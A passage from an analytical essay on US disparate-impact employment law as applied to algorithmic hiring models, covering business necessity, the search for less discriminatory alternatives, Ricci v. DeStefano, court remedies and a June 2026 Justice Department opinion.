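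Grimmelmann and Westreich found a precedent in lending, where a federal bank regulator advised in 1997 that a variable in a credit-scoring model should have both a statistical relationship to repayment and "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". But Title VII contains no such phrase, and the imaginary court in their essay has to reject the part of the Guidelines that accepts statistics alone. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whose work prompted the essay, thought existing law would favour the employer.

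An honest explanation is also hard to give. When features duplicate one another, the weights may not show which one matters, and a lawyer can invent a plausible explanation for almost any feature. A simpler test is whether scores predict performance within each group, herbivores and carnivores. Zootopia's model fails because everyone in a group gets the same score. A model that passed could still deduct points through a proxy for species, but the employer would at least have shown that the model also measures something else.

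### The case for accuracy alone

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative* (2023), King and Wang, two lawyers at the employment firm Littler Mendelson, defend the use of unexplained correlations. They point out that criterion validity requires the measure of performance, but not the features, to be job related. If left-handed people did better at a mental task that the job required, an employer could in principle select for left-handedness without knowing why. They add that doctors have long prescribed medicines whose workings nobody fully understood.

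They worry more about whether a correlation will last. A model might learn that good programmers visit certain websites. When those websites go out of fashion, the model will start to recommend the wrong people. They suggest excluding features such as recreational habits, which would also bring the model closer to the requirements of the job.

The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery even if nobody knows how. A study of existing employees shows only that scores and performance are correlated, and in Zootopia species could explain both. Hiring a random sample of applicants regardless of score would show how low scorers perform, but the score might still be a proxy for species.

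Courts have rarely had to decide whether an employer can defend a hiring process by showing that it works, without being able to explain it. King and Wang quote Selmi's *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), which reports that no employer had used this defense in a disparate-impact case. Accuracy should be enough if the target is sound and the scores predict performance within each group, on data the developer did not use. An employer that cannot show this has not ruled out that its model selects by race or sex.

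### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Even an accurate model may be unnecessary if another would work as well with a smaller disparity. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but use the features differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Xiang (2022) discusses this effect alongside the problem of proxies. For example, years of experience and years since graduation usually rise together, so one model can rely on the first and another on the second. The two models will treat most applicants similarly, but not someone with a long career break.

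Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and we know that 250 from each group would do it well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men passed | 300, of whom 200 would do well | 240, of whom 180 would do well |
| Women passed | 150, of whom 125 would do well | 210, of whom 145 would do well |
| Total passed | 450, of whom 325 would do well | 450, of whom 325 would do well |
| Applicants judged correctly | 85% | 85% |
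| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Each model makes 300 mistakes, but on different people. Model A rejects 125 women and 50 men who would have done well, while model B rejects 105 such women and 70 such men. An employer that built only model A would have no reason to suspect that model B existed.

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that, because equally accurate alternatives usually exist, an employer should have to show that it made a reasonable search for one before it can claim that its model is justified. Their proposal would make the party with the data and the engineers responsible for the search. But Title VII makes the plaintiff prove that an alternative exists, so a court could adopt the proposal only by treating the search as part of the employer's proof of business necessity. The Guidelines, while they remain in effect, offer some support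 because they call for employers to investigate alternatives during a validation study.

### How developers search, and the limits

The simplest search is to train many models with different features, samples or starting settings, discard the inaccurate ones, and compare the disparities of the rest. A developer can also make the disparity part of training, so that the computer looks for the settings with the lowest value of:

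prediction error + λ × gap between selection rates

When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. Raising λ in small steps shows how much accuracy is lost with each reduction in the gap. The developer needs to know the sex or race of the people in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need that information about applicants.

A developer who tests many models will find some that look better only by luck. If the test data include 1,000 men and 1,000 women and about 20% of each group pass, chance typically moves the measured gap between their pass rates by about 1.8 percentage points. Among 100 models with the same true gap and independent errors, the one with the smallest measured gap would appear about 4.5 points better than it is. The exaggeration is usually smaller when every model is tested on the same applicants, because their errors are correlated, but the developer should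 still check the chosen model on fresh data.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They found that a purely numerical definition fails without data held back for testing, and that the law therefore needs a standard of reasonableness. They also identified mathematical and computational limits on the search for such an algorithm, but showed that these are weak enough to allow useful searches.

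King and Wang propose a different constraint, under which the computer would consider, during development, only models whose selections include at least as large a share of women as the current workforce. They distinguish this from a quota because it does not guarantee any result among later applicants. But the current workforce is a poor baseline. If it is 30% women and half of the applicants are women, a model whose selections are 30% women satisfies the constraint with an impact ratio of 0.43. If only a fifth of the applicants are women, selecting 30% women puts men at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.58. Comparing selection rates among qualified applicants would avoid both problems.

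No court has said how close two models' accuracy must be either, according to King and Wang. A significance test can give different answers for the same gap in accuracy, depending on how many people are chosen. Suppose 70% of the people chosen by the current model succeed, compared with 69% for the alternative. With 1,000 people chosen by each, z is about 0.5 and the models look equal. With 50,000 each, z is about 3.4 and the alternative looks worse. The consequences of one extra failure in every 100 hires would be a better guide, and they depend on whether the job is stocking shelves or flying aircraft.

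### Why plaintiffs have lost at the last step

King and Wang found 40 to 50 cases in which plaintiffs proposed an alternative, but none of the plaintiffs proved one. Many proposals lacked detail. For example, when the Chicago Teachers Union challenged layoffs that the school board had tied to falling enrolment, it suggested other criteria but did not specify which ones.

Other plaintiffs proposed specific alternatives and lost on effectiveness or cost. Mississippi Power & Light had raised the pass mark on an aptitude test from 150 to 180, and two Black employees who failed wanted the old mark restored. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the company because it showed that the higher mark made successful applicants significantly more likely to become proficient, and it estimated the savings. In Cleveland, women who wanted to be firefighters proposed a new scoring system. The highest-scoring woman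 had ranked 334th, and the city hired about 40 people a year, so the court doubted that rescoring would get any woman hired.

A screening model removes some of these obstacles. An expert who has the employer's applications and performance records can train an alternative, run both models on the same applications, and report the accuracy and impact ratio of each. The plaintiffs in Chicago could not offer a comparison this precise. But applicants' data can be hard to get, as the Workday plaintiffs have shown.

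The timing of the refusal may also help the plaintiff. Title VII uses the present tense, applying when an employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative. King and Wang note that the Seventh Circuit has read this to mean a past refusal, but they think a refusal at any time before judgment might count. On that reading, a plaintiff could find a better model during the lawsuit, offer it and rely on the employer's refusal.

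### *Ricci* and changes made because of race

An employer that finds a better model on its own faces a different risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had used a written exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and few Black candidates were among the top scorers. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, so high-scoring white and Hispanic candidates lost their chance of promotion and sued.

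The Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that the city had acted because of race, and that an employer may do this to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides a racial gap in the results, the city needed strong evidence that the exam was not job related or that an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative existed. The Second Circuit later explained that this standard requires more than speculation but less than the proof a plaintiff would need to win.

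The Court distinguished discarding test results from designing a fair test. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The 1991 Act separately forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race or sex. The Seventh Circuit held that Chicago's fire department broke this rule by making separate promotion lists for Black and white candidates.

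| Change to a screening model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Comparing designs before use and choosing an equally accurate one with a smaller gap | Safest, although a rejected applicant might challenge the motive |
| Including the gap in training, then applying one formula to everyone | Defensible under *Ricci*, but unsettled |
| Discarding applicants' scores because of their racial pattern and scoring them again | Requires a strong basis in evidence |
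| Adding points for women or using a lower cutoff for them | Forbidden |

King and Wang believe a search during development avoids New Haven's mistake, because the employer has not yet tested anyone and cannot know who will gain or lose. This is a good argument for a new model but is harder to apply to one that already scores applicants every day. An employer that replaces such a model in June should use the new version for applications from June onwards and leave May's decisions unchanged, unless it has the evidence *Ricci* requires. It should also record its comparison of the two models, which would be its best evidence that the old model exposed it to liability.

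### Repairing a model when no part is to blame

A court can order an employer to stop using a model without knowing why it produced a disparity. An order to replace the model is harder to write. The Fifth Circuit vacated the Lufkin injunction because it was too vague, and an order to "remove bias from the model" would also be too vague.

| Repair | What an order could specify | How to check it | Main risk |
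|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The training data, the permitted features, the test data and the rule for choosing a version | Run the old and new versions on the same saved applications | The new version learns the same disparity |
| Change the target | The new measure of performance and how the employer collects it | Compare the measure across groups, then validate the new model | The new measure is also biased |
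| Change the cutoff | One number for all applicants to a job | Count who passes, using the recorded scores | More interviews or weaker hires |
| Hide scores from recruiters | Recruiters record their choice before they see a score | Inspect the system's timestamps | Recruiters lose useful information |
| Drop the tool | The tool, the jobs, the date and what replaces it | Inspect the records and measure the replacement | The replacement has a larger disparity |

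An order to retrain the model needs the most detail, because retraining on the same data and target will tend to produce the same gap. The order could require the employer to train several versions, exclude any that are less accurate than the old model by more than a stated amount, and adopt the remaining version with the smallest gap on fresh applications. Nobody would have to decide which feature caused the original disparity. The employer would then report the counts, the impact ratio and a confidence interval every six months, and an expert could check its work by rerunning the saved versions.

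Such an order sets a procedure for choosing a model without fixing the share of women or Black applicants the employer must hire. This difference matters because the Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that orders imposing racial targets could raise difficult constitutional questions.

A new target makes sense when the old one caused the problem, for example because the model learned to imitate recruiters' choices. The employer might replace those choices with the number of customer problems an employee solves. If men get the easier calls, though, the new measure will favour them too. Collecting enough data may also take a year or more, so the order has to specify how the employer will choose people in the meantime.

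Changing the cutoff is quick and easy to verify. In the insurance company example, lowering it from 70 to 60 raised the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.92, but it also raised the number of people passed to recruiters from 450 to 980. An employer could instead use banding, which treats scores as equal when they differ by less than the test's margin of error. Banding stops a model from rejecting someone over a difference that small, but the employer then needs a fair way to choose among people in the same band. The Ninth Circuit approved banding as a remedy for past discrimination in San Francisco's police department.

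Dropping a selection rule is the cleanest remedy when nobody needs the rule. But an employer that drops a hiring model still has to choose among its applicants. If recruiters take over without fixed criteria, the employer may replace a model that an expert can test with a process like Lufkin's. An order to drop a model should therefore require the employer to measure whatever replaces it.

### The Justice Department opinion of June 2026

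The federal government now interprets each step of a disparate-impact claim more narrowly. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from their enforcement of civil rights law, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them.

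The Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not. It argued mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, as New Haven did. It proposed saving the statute, instead of declaring it invalid, by limiting liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

To prove business necessity under the opinion, an employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements would be presumed job related. Almost any model with a modest correlation could meet this standard, so Grimmelmann and Westreich's dispute with their critics would hardly matter.

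This is the weakest part of the opinion. It would presume that the kinds of requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs* are valid, although Congress tied business necessity to that decision. Even under the *Wards Cove* standard, which Congress replaced, a practice had to be more than helpful. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given Duke Power's history of segregation. But the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no discriminatory intent.

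As part of its strict reading of causation, the Office of Legal Counsel argues in a footnote that the defence would be impossible to apply unless the plaintiff identified a specific practice, because the employer would not know what to justify. The 1991 exception for inseparable processes avoids this problem by treating the whole process as the practice. The opinion quotes the clauses on either side of the exception but never mentions it, so a court that adopted the opinion would still have to decide what the exception means.

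The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion requires an alternative to be as effective as the employer's model, including in its cost. If cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. An alternative with 69% successful hires would probably fail this test if the employer's model had 70%, no matter how much smaller the alternative's disparity was. The opinion bases this standard partly on *Wards Cove*, which Congress excluded from the law on alternatives, and partly on the *Watson* plurality, which did not bind lower courts.

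The opinion creates a further difficulty for employers that search for better models. It treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet an employer that accepts a plaintiff's less discriminatory alternative, as Title VII directs, will usually do so to reduce a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel does not explain how an employer can do this without risking liability for intentional discrimination.

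The opinion's criticism of the Guidelines is stronger. They list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. Few small employers could produce this documentation without a consultant. The opinion also criticizes the Guidelines for making employers look for the component responsible for a disparity, a task the statute gives to the plaintiff. Simpler rules would address the complaint about paperwork without lowering the standard of proof.

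The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excludes age claims from its opinion. It explains in a footnote that age is not a suspect class under the Constitution, so disparate-impact claims based on age do not raise the same problems. The opinion therefore does not affect the age collective in the Workday case, even if a court accepted the opinion in full.

The civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC (2026) and its partners published an explainer on what they consider the opinion's errors. They maintain that employers must still address practices that cause unjustified disparities. Epstein Becker Green, which advises employers, says the opinion does not end disparate-impact liability. The opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts, and according to the firm, no court had yet considered its new readings.

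The EEOC also cannot turn those readings into binding law, because its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as it acknowledges in its regulatory plan (EEOC, 2026). It can withdraw its own guidance, and on 6 July 2026 it rescinded its affirmative-action guidelines, another target of the opinion. Seyfarth reports that Lucas expects a future proposal to address the issues the opinion raised about the Uniform Guidelines.

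Some states, by contrast, have recently expanded disparate-impact liability. Epstein Becker Green lists New Jersey among them and says that Illinois and Maryland have passed bills to write it into their statutes.

If the Guidelines ended, an employer with a screening model would still have to prove its defence but would lose the standard method of proving it. The National Law Review notes that courts may still find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive, and that an employer that throws away its validation records may need them in a later case.
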